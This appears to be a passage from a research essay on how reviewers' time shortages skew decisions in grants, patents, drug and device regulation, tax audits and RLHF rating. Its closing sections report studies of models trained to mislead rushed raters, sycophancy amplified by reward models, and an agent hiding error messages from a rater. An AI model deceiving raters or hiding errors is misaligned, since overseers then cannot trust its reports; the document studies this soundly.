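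Citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, which is related to merit but also depends on the size of the field and the fame of the authors. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains further problems with comparing accepted and rejected papers. Authors may use the reviewers' advice to improve a rejected paper before another journal publishes it, so its later citations don't prove the first version deserved acceptance. Rejected papers also come out later and miss the extra citations that a prestigious journal attracts.

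*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by one social simulation journal and published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for the papers it accepted. Some of that gap may come from the journal's readership. Comparing rejected papers with each other gives more convincing evidence, since none of them benefited from the journal's name. Card and DellaVigna's study of economics journals, summarised in Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, found that rejected papers with better reviews later received more citations.

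Grant decisions are harder to check than decisions about papers. An author can take a rejected paper elsewhere, where it can still collect citations, but a project that nobody funds may never happen and so leave none.

### A case's place in the pile

In the best-known study of order and fatigue, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. After the break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that tired judges chose the easier decision, which was to keep the prisoner in jail.

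Critics doubt that fatigue explains much of this. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to succeed, tended to go last before a break. Glöckner (2016) showed with simulations that sensible planning could also produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly unfavourable ones then. The study therefore can't show how much the order itself mattered.

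At the engineering firm, Criscuolo and colleagues knew the order in which one panel discussed 267 of the proposals. Novelty helped a project less as the meeting went on. Their coefficients suggest that the most novel projects did only slightly worse late in a meeting, while ordinary ones did noticeably better. This is consistent with reviewers getting tired and becoming more generous towards projects they find easy to approve, but someone chose the order and may have left routine projects until the end.

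If fatigue does push people towards the easiest decision, its effect depends on what that decision is. It was refusal for the judges and approval for the people testing Anthropic's programming agent. A grantmaker who reads 40 summaries in an afternoon may reject more of the later ones, while someone checking 40 alerts may dismiss more of the later alerts. Shuffling the order separately for each reviewer would at least prevent the same cases from always coming last.

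### Who can afford to try again

When decisions depend partly on luck, applicants benefit from being able to apply more than once. Suppose two equally good projects each have a 25% chance of winning in any round, and the rounds are independent. A team that can apply up to three times has a 58% chance of winning, compared with 25% for a team that can apply only once. If reviewers were perfectly accurate, resubmitting an unchanged proposal would not help.

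Boudreau and colleagues cite research showing that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the projects they describe. Some of those projects were presumably worth dropping, but others may have belonged to people who needed a salary before the next deadline.

At the IETF, a draft expired after six months unless its authors revised it, and 5 or even 10 revisions before publication were not unusual. Persistence depended partly on reputation. In Simcoe and Waguespack's data, drafts by chairs went through more revisions, and the advantage appeared to shrink when the announcement hid the chair's name. Authors who get replies have something to work on and a reason to continue, so a little early attention can lead to a better draft. Unknown authors may give up because nobody answered, which is easy to mistake for a lack of commitment.

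No study seems to have tested whether applicants who persist gain more when reviewers are busier. They probably do, because noisier decisions make another attempt more worthwhile, though longer queues also make waiting harder. A university laboratory can wait five months for a funder's answer more easily than an independent researcher can. Some AI safety funders offer no second round, so neither can benefit from persistence with them.

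### What a short summary leaves out

IJCAI 2020, an AI conference, provides partial evidence of what is lost in triage. Senior committee members voted on which papers to reject before full review, and *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* (Bessiere, 2021) compared their votes with later decisions. But papers rejected in the first phase never got a full review, so this kind of comparison cannot show how many of them were good, as a full review of a random sample could.

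We can therefore only infer which AI safety research a summary of 300 or 500 words would serve badly. Reviewers may learn less from a summary of unfamiliar work, even if they have nothing against such work. Suppose the earlier funder with time for 125 full reviews has a screening signal whose correlation with quality is 0.5 for familiar projects but only 0.3 for unfamiliar ones. The table shows the chance that an excellent project, two standard deviations above average, gets a full review.

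| Proposals received | Familiar project | Unfamiliar project |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 27% | 16% |

The funder would not notice anything wrong, because the same share of familiar and unfamiliar proposals would pass. But the two groups would differ in which proposals pass. With 1,000 proposals, an unfamiliar project one standard deviation *below* average has a 6% chance of a full review, compared with 3% for a familiar project of the same quality. If reviewers are also biased against novelty, unfamiliar projects do worse still.

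Proposals for new theory are probably the clearest case. Someone who wants to define mathematically when an AI system has a goal can state the aim in 500 words, but may need ten pages to explain why the work is likely to succeed. A proposal to run an established test for deception on a new model needs little explanation, because reviewers already know the method and can picture the result.

Projects that combine distant fields face a similar difficulty, and the novelty measures in both grant studies were designed to detect such combinations. For example, a plan to verify an international agreement on AI training by inspecting chips needs a reviewer who can judge both the engineering and the diplomacy. A specialist in only one of these could reject the plan for a flaw in the half they understand, or approve it because they miss a flaw in the other half.

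Summaries also leave out the details that separate careful work from careless work. Two teams might propose to test whether a popular safety technique still works under attack, and describe the project in almost the same words, even though only one has thought about how an attacker would adapt. Reviewers who can't tell them apart are likely to choose the team with the better-known members. Similarly, when research could be dangerous, the summary may omit the step that carries the risk.

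A track record can make up for some of this, but not every applicant has one. A mathematician who is new to AI safety can list papers from another field, but a self-taught researcher with nothing to list has to rely on the summary. A reviewer with more time could read a draft or talk to the applicant.

Still, newcomers' limited time is a strong argument for short forms. Someone without a salary may spend an hour on an application but not the hundred or more that a science grant can take. A longer form might exclude more unusual projects than it helped. Extra pages also wouldn't necessarily remove the bias against novelty, since the medical school's reviewers had six pages to read and still gave the most novel proposals low scores. Funders could keep the short form and let applicants attach a longer argument, which reviewers would read only if the summary left them in doubt.

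## What happens to decisions when regulators fall behind?

Regulators usually have to answer everyone who applies, whereas a funder can leave most proposals unread and still do its job. When regulators run short of time, the default outcome largely determines what kind of mistake they make. A US patent examiner must grant an application unless they find a reason to refuse it, so too little time leads to bad patents. In Europe, a manufacturer cannot sell a new pacemaker until an assessor has certified it, so a shortage of assessors' time keeps good pacemakers from patients.

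### Patents: approval unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse

US law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner at the Patent Office must state a proper reason to refuse one. The most common reasons depend on *prior art*, the earlier patents and publications that show what people already knew. A single earlier document can prove that an invention is not new. Showing that it is obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to find several documents that each cover part of the invention and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search, the written decision and discussions with the applicant's lawyer.

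Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied what happens when those hours shrink. Each time the office promotes an examiner to a higher grade, it expects them to finish an application in roughly 10% to 15% less time. An examiner who rises from the lowest grade in the study to the highest ends up with about half the time for the same kind of case. The allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for compound tools, one of the simplest.

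The researchers obtained staff records through freedom of information requests and matched about 9,000 examiners to more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. They then followed each examiner from grade to grade. Where the table gives a range, the smaller change is adjusted for the examiner's years of experience.

| Outcome | Average | Change from lowest to highest grade |
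|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | Up 10 to 19 points |
| Share of the examiner's objections based on obviousness | 45% | Down 5 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | Down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | Down 7 points |

With less time, examiners did less of the searching, made less use of the slowest kind of objection and granted more patents.

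This is among the best evidence that reviewing time changes decisions. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners did not simply receive better ones. Because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, Frakes and Wasserman could also separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. The grant rate jumped at each promotion, then eventually fell with time in the grade. Among examiners who had spent nine years or more at the top grade, the grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived. If examiners had become lazier with age, the rate should have kept rising. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either, because examiners also get pay rises within a grade, which leave their hours unchanged.

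Promotion to the top two steps also gives examiners the right to sign off some or all of their decisions without a supervisor, which could itself raise grant rates. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where the supervision rules stayed the same. Obviousness objections, the most time-consuming kind, fell more than any other, and examiners who were merely taking advantage of looser supervision would have less reason to drop those in particular. Supervisors may still have relaxed their checks informally, which the records would not show.

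The comparison with Europe and Japan, whose patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application, suggests that many of the extra patents were mistakes. If the most senior examiners have a grant rate 19 percentage points higher than they had as juniors, about a quarter of their grants are extra. Those extra patents would have to succeed abroad about 27 points less often than the rest to lower the average success rate there by 7 points. This rough calculation assumes that inventions also submitted abroad follow the same pattern as the others.

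Frakes and Wasserman studied the time examiners have for each application, not the number of applications waiting. The two are less closely connected than one might expect, because the Patent Office has barely changed its time allowances since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010. When more applications arrive, the queue grows, so inventors wait longer for an examination that is still too short. In early 2025, more than 800,000 applications were awaiting a first examination.

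With a fixed budget, the patent office can shorten the queue or examine more carefully, but not both. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling the time examiners spend on each application would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points and halve the number of applications the same staff could finish. They suspect that the office gives too much weight to speed because invalid patents are harder to recognise than a backlog is to count. In 2008 the office described reducing delay and the backlog as its "biggest challenge", and in 2015 an inspector general found its checks on the quality of examiners' decisions largely ineffective.

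The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that examining patents more carefully would not be worth the money. Few patents end up in court, so it may be cheaper to let judges examine those few than to examine every application thoroughly. Frakes and Wasserman reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that giving all examiners as many hours per application as the most junior grade gets would prevent 40,000 to 45,000 grants a year and save more in litigation than it cost in salaries. Some of the harm also never reaches court, because a small company may pay for a licence or abandon a product when it can't afford to challenge a bad patent.

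Giving examiners more time would not remove every pressure to approve applications. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining applications. The patent office also relies on issuance and renewal fees, which it collects only on patents it grants. These fees stay the same when an examiner is promoted, so they cannot explain why examiners approve more applications after promotion, but they give the office a reason to tolerate the increase.

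In some AI oversight, as in patent examination, the burden of proof falls on the reviewer. An evaluator has to prove that a model is dangerous before its developer will delay a release, so if the evaluation is too short to find that proof, the release goes ahead.

### Drugs: a decision by a fixed date

Companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a late review keeps the drug off the market. Until 1992 the agency had no review deadlines, and drug companies and patients' groups complained that it was too slow. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies fees it could spend on more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to aim to decide 90% of applications within a set time. The target for standard drugs was 12 months, and fell to 10 months after 1997. For drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments,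 it is 6 months.

An agency that is often late risks losing fee income, though an overdue drug is not approved automatically. The law shortened the wait. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that some of this speed harmed patients. They found that 14% of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most severe kind on a US label, compared with 3% of drugs it approved at other times.

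The FDA objected immediately. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and FDA official Douglas Throckmorton pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports the corrected figures that Carpenter published that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too.

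The gap remained after the correction, but the corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so a few errors could change the result considerably. The corrected data also put only 28% of approvals near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined "near" differently.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It showed convincingly that deadlines affect when the agency decides. For drugs with a six-month target, the approval rate among those still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in the twelfth month under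 the original target and in the tenth after the target changed.

The same researchers found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. They suggested that staff hurried the last stage of review, when they settle the label's warnings and plan how to manage known risks.

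But drugs with troubling data probably take longer to review, and more of them may still be undecided as the deadline approaches. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have more safety problems even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the drugs with others that had taken about as long to approve before deadlines existed, and reported similar results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in the data and thought the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the argument, as did Carpenter.

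Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided some of these difficulties by studying calendar dates instead of official deadlines. In the United States, 15% of drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, about twice the average for other months. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the share was 21%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and, in the United States, before Thanksgiving. They rose before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the West. No regulator in the study had a formal target for the calendar year. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, yet its approvals peaked in December.

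Cohen and colleagues concluded that regulatory staff like to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved during these rushes had significantly more reports of harmful effects, including deaths, than drugs approved for the same diseases at other times. Drugs approved in the rush did not appear more novel or harder to review, and companies had not timed their applications to get a decision in December.

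In years when regulators had approved few drugs before December, they approved especially many that month, and those drugs had even more reported problems. The regulators may have had more cases left to finish, or they may have worried that their annual total would look low. Cohen and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no dates for rejections.

They estimated that hurried reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a little haste could do good, but relaxing the standard only in December would still make no sense. The researchers proposed spreading approvals over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods another review before final clearance.

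These studies tracked only approved drugs, so they cannot show whether hurried reviewers also reject good ones. Rejecting a drug would be an easy way to meet a target, because it counts as a decision and sends the work back to the company.

More attention from regulators can also save time without making drugs less safe. Since 2012 the FDA's breakthrough therapy programme has given developers of some promising drugs extra advice from senior staff. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) summarises a study in which the programme shortened late-stage development by 23%, and the drugs proved as safe as similar ones. Inexperienced companies saved more time than experienced ones in the final stage of trials. The programme sped up the work before an application more than the review itself, and participating developers submitted better-designed trials.

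### Medical devices: waiting for a certificate

In 2017 the European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which took effect in 2021. Manufacturers of all but the simplest products need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products and that charges the manufacturer for the work. These bodies have to assess new devices and reassess many that were already on sale under the old rules. All 53 answered the official survey that the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) helps run.

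By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications. About 15,700 applications, or 55%, had neither a certificate nor a refusal, although manufacturers may have withdrawn some of them.

The usual problem for manufacturers in this system is the wait for a decision. Only 5% of decisions were refusals, and most of those weren't judgements that a device was unsafe. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* lists the main reasons for refusal as incomplete applications (39%) and products outside the body's remit (26%).

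Notified bodies do not seem to be getting much faster. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that members of their trade association, Team-NB, had received 25,978 applications under the device regulation by the end of 2025. They had issued 17,260 certificates by then, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), though that total appears to include certificates for diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation. Two of the 41 members had issued more than 1,000 each and 33 had issued fewer than 300, so authorising another small body would add little capacity at first.

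RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* gives a lower total for 2025, 16,453, and a 2024 total of 11,292. Members therefore issued about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and between 5,200 and 6,000 in 2025. At that rate, they would need almost three years to clear the 15,700 applications open in February 2025, even if no more arrived. Bodies outside the association would shorten that time somewhat.

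IPN also reports that when a notified body has to assess the product as well as the manufacturer's quality controls, certification takes 13 to 18 months on average at 60% of bodies and 19 to 24 months at 29%, counted from when the contract is signed. Getting from application to contract takes about two more months, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy.

More assessors would remove only part of this delay. On average, notified bodies account for 42% of the time and manufacturers for the other 58%, for example while they answer questions or gather missing evidence. If notified bodies worked twice as fast and manufacturers did not, an 18-month process would still take more than 14 months. Better applications might save as much time as extra staff.

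In 2023, with many old certificates about to expire, the EU extended its deadlines for medical devices already on sale. These devices had needed a new certificate by May 2024, but the highest-risk ones now have until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028, if the manufacturer applied in time. Makers of older diagnostic tests have later deadlines. Emergo by UL says many of them must apply by May 2026 or May 2027, and that about 90% of manufacturers who used to certify their own tests now need a notified body.

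Under the extension, a device already on sale can stay there while it waits for assessment, even though nobody has checked it against the stricter rules. But a new device has to stay off the market until it is assessed, even if it is safer. The queue therefore protects existing products from competition, and patients may have to keep using an older device while its replacement waits for an assessor.

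Small companies probably suffer most from delay, since a start-up with one product has nothing else to sell. The breakthrough therapy results fit this, because inexperienced companies gained most from regulators' attention. But there is little direct evidence. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges. The study covers companies of every size and attributes the cuts to the complexity of the rules, so it does not show how delay affects small companies.

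The device figures are also weak evidence about reviewing capacity in general. The regulation required manufacturers to provide more evidence and, at the same time, required more products to go through notified bodies, which had to requalify. No comparison separates the effect of having too few assessors from the effect of stricter evidence requirements.

The EU's AI Act relies on some of the same organisations. If a medical device contains AI and already needs a notified body, that body must also check it against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Developers of most other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own products. The Act doesn't send general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to notified bodies. So a queue like the one for devices is mainly a risk for AI in regulated products.

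As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply its high-risk rules to such products from August 2027 and to other high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to August 2028 and December 2027 respectively, because the technical standards that companies and assessors need were late. A delay gives notified bodies time to hire people who understand AI, but it also leaves systems on sale for longer without the checks, much as the extensions for older medical devices did.

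### Tax audits: choosing the cheap case

The US Internal Revenue Service audits very few of the returns it receives and accepts most of the others largely as filed. Its main decision is therefore which returns to examine. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the agency audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not know anyone's race when it selects returns.

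The researchers did not know taxpayers' race either, so they used names and addresses to estimate how likely each taxpayer was to be Black, then calculated upper and lower limits within which the true difference in audit rates should lie. The data covered 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014, according to Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. Together with the ratios, this implies that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.6% of Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% of others.

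Much of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers make 21% of these claims but face 43% of the audits of claimants. A Black claimant is therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant, so differences in who claims the credit don't fully explain the disparity.

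Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate of Black taxpayers largely to what the IRS sets its selection system to find. The agency gives priority to people who claim too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to those who owe no tax. These audits often check whether a child counts as the claimant's dependant, and staff can ask for proof by post. The researchers also considered a system that looked for the largest total underpayment of tax, with the same number of audits of people who claim the credits. Black taxpayers would make up a smaller share of those audited, and the IRS would detect more unpaid tax. Auditors would spend more time on business income and deductions and less on dependants. However, each audit would cost more.

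Staffing matters because some audits take much longer than others. Suppose an audit by post takes 5 hours and recovers $5,000, while an audit of a small business takes 50 hours and recovers $80,000. With 1,000 staff hours, an office can complete 200 postal audits and recover $1 million, or 20 business audits and recover $1.6 million. An office that wants to report many audits will choose the postal ones, even though it collects less. These figures are invented, and if a business audit recovered only $40,000, the postal audits would also bring in more money.

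The IRS has long said that it lacks the staff to pursue complicated returns. Nonprofit Quarterly cites an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, in which the audit rate for millionaires fell by 61% between 2010 and 2018. This fits the idea that a shortage of auditors pushes the agency towards simple cases, but Elzayn and colleagues did not test that idea. They changed the objective and kept the number of audits of credit claimants fixed, so their results show that the objective matters but don't show whether more staff would have reduced the disparity. If the objective stayed the same, extra auditors might examine more people who claim the credit.

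The risk has probably grown since then. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in July 2025 that the IRS had lost about a quarter of its staff since January. The agency had promised in 2023 to cut back on mail audits of people who claim the credit. With fewer staff, it will find that promise harder to keep without auditing fewer people overall.

AI developers could create the same incentive by judging a monitoring team on the number of alerts it closes. The team would score best by starting with alerts it could settle in a minute and leaving the long, confusing agent logs until later, but a capable agent's misbehaviour may be easiest to miss in those logs.

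The table compares the four regulators, with the evidence judged by how well it shows that a shortage of reviewing time caused the error.

| Regulator | Default outcome | Typical error | Who pays | Strength of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patent Office | The applicant gets the patent | Invalid patents | Competitors and their customers | Strong: the same examiners granted more when they had less time, and assignment was largely random |
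| FDA, new drugs | The drug stays off the market, but the agency risks losing fees if it is late | Approvals that overlook a risk | Patients who take the drug | Strong for the timing of approvals, disputed for safety |
| European notified bodies | New devices wait, and older ones stay on sale | Delay for new devices, and late checks on old ones | Patients and makers of new devices | Weak: stricter rules and heavier workloads arrived together |
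| US Internal Revenue Service | The return stands | Too many audits of simple returns and too few of complex ones | Low-income claimants, and the public through lost revenue | Good for the effect of the audit objective, weak for the effect of staffing |

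## What does training on human ratings reward when raters are short of time?

A rushed rater can do wider damage than a rushed patent examiner, because AI developers use ratings to train the language model that wrote the answers. The examiner may let through one bad patent, but if raters regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, the trained model may make that mistake more often than before.

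### From comparisons to a trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters look at two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. From these choices a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give any answer a score.
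3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had after the first stage.

The second stage typically relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answer *A* scores *d* points more than answer *B*, then

chance that a rater prefers *A* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

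Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. They can't tell from the choices alone whether a rater checked an answer or just liked how it looked.

### Fifteen minutes instead of thirty

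A developer with 1,000 hours of raters' time can get 20,000 comparisons at three minutes each or 4,000 at fifteen. The developer also decides how much the raters need to know about the subject and which answers they see. In the third stage, the language model writes far more answers than people could rate, so the reward model scores them.

This is why a shortage of raters doesn't produce a queue like the one for medical devices. Every answer in the sample gets a verdict more or less on time. But raters have to choose even when they can't check a claim in time, so their verdicts may depend on what they can see quickly, such as fluency, length and a confident tone.

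*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research which found that people approve flawed answers that are long, assertive or flattering to their own views. In one study it cites, a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in rating data. These findings don't show that haste is the cause, because raters with plenty of time might prefer longer answers too.

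Raters complain about being rushed. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the Guardian's account of a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes regardless of the time limit, so the cut reduced only the time for checking. Raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

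The US union CWA surveyed 160 data workers, whose jobs included rating search results and reviewing videos as well as judging chatbots. Of the 69% who had target times, more than half thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the targets. If people mostly skip the long tasks, the answers that are hardest to check may be the least likely to get a rating. The union has an interest in such findings, but it is hard to dismiss one worker's example of getting five minutes' pay to check a video that could last three hours.

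In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google said its raters' work helps measure how well its systems perform but that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, rushed ratings would mislead Google about its progress without training the model to make mistakes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful conditions also change what raters prefer. Raters on the same project work under the same conditions, so their preferences could all shift in the same direction, and averaging many ratings would not remove the shift. They propose a way to test this but have no data yet.

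### When most raters miss the mistake

Suppose a language model gives a plain, correct answer to a certain type of question 80% of the time and a polished answer with a mistake in it the other 20%. Raters compare one of each. They choose the plain answer if they notice the mistake and the polished one if they miss it.

If a share *m* of raters miss the mistake, the polished answer wins a share *m* of the comparisons. To fit this, the reward model must score the polished answer ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) higher than the plain one. At *m* = 60% the polished answer scores 0.41 points higher, and at *m* = 40% it scores 0.41 points lower.

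*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the formula for the third stage. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power *β* × score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *β* measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. In this example, training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by (*m*/(1 − *m*)) to the power *β*.

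| Raters who miss the mistake | Flawed answers before training | After light training (*β* = 1) | After hard training (*β* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 99.6% |

When 40% of raters miss the mistake, hard training almost eliminates it, but when 60% miss it, the flawed answer becomes the usual one. If a shorter timer raised the share from 40% to 60%, the same training would damage the model instead of repairing it, although the change in the ratings would look modest.

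Buying more quick ratings would not help. With 20,000 of them, a developer would measure the polished answer's 60% win rate more precisely, but would still train on ratings that favor it. A majority vote among three independent raters would be worse, because the majority would miss the mistake about 65% of the time. Giving raters more time would help if it brought the share who miss the mistake below half.

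The example is harsher than reality in some ways. Raters don't always choose the more polished answer when they see nothing wrong with either, and training can only amplify mistakes the model already sometimes makes.

Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with users who are wrong. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and produced 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement with the user's mistake on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

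This is good evidence that optimising for a score amplifies its faults, but it is little evidence about how time pressure affects raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. A rater with ten minutes to look up the fact would probably share fewer misconceptions, but the researchers did not compare raters with different amounts of time.

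### The experiment with a three-minute limit

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. They trained small language models, now long out of date, and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

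The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The other used a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that raters approved | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points | Up 14.3 points |
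| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on a few simple tests, which some wrong programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

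The time limit can't explain these increases by itself, because raters had the same limit before and after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But no rater had more than ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters with more time would have resisted the trained models' arguments.

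Haste may also have affected the training, though differently for each model. The task-specific reward model learned from the judgements of people who had no time limit. The general reward model learned from those of Chatbot Arena users, and Wen and colleagues note that such users often spend as little as a minute on an evaluation. For programming, the researchers designed the reward to imitate quick checking. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

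### What went wrong in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original study's code and found that the training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models received no passage at all, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer was correct. The language model could therefore raise its score only by sounding convincing.

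The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller repairs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the other two models. They found milder versions of the same fault in the programming task. The software had cut about 35% of the prompts short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused raters.

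Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out on purpose, since real raters with limited time can't check long documents either. The paper doesn't mention this, and the critics concluded that the omission was a bug. Even if it was, it is informative about an extreme shortage of time, because a reward model without the passage is in the same position as a rater who never opens it. When the critics removed the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed close to chance. So access to the text made a large difference, though both the judge and the language model had lost the passages.

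*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) derives mathematically what RLHF rewards when a rater sees only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent runs commands on a computer and the rater sees only a log. If the rater is not suspicious enough, the agent earns the most reward by hiding its error messages. If the rater is too suspicious, it earns the most by printing a long log to prove that it succeeded, which the rater would prefer not to read. A rater who has the whole record but time for only the first page faces much the same problem.

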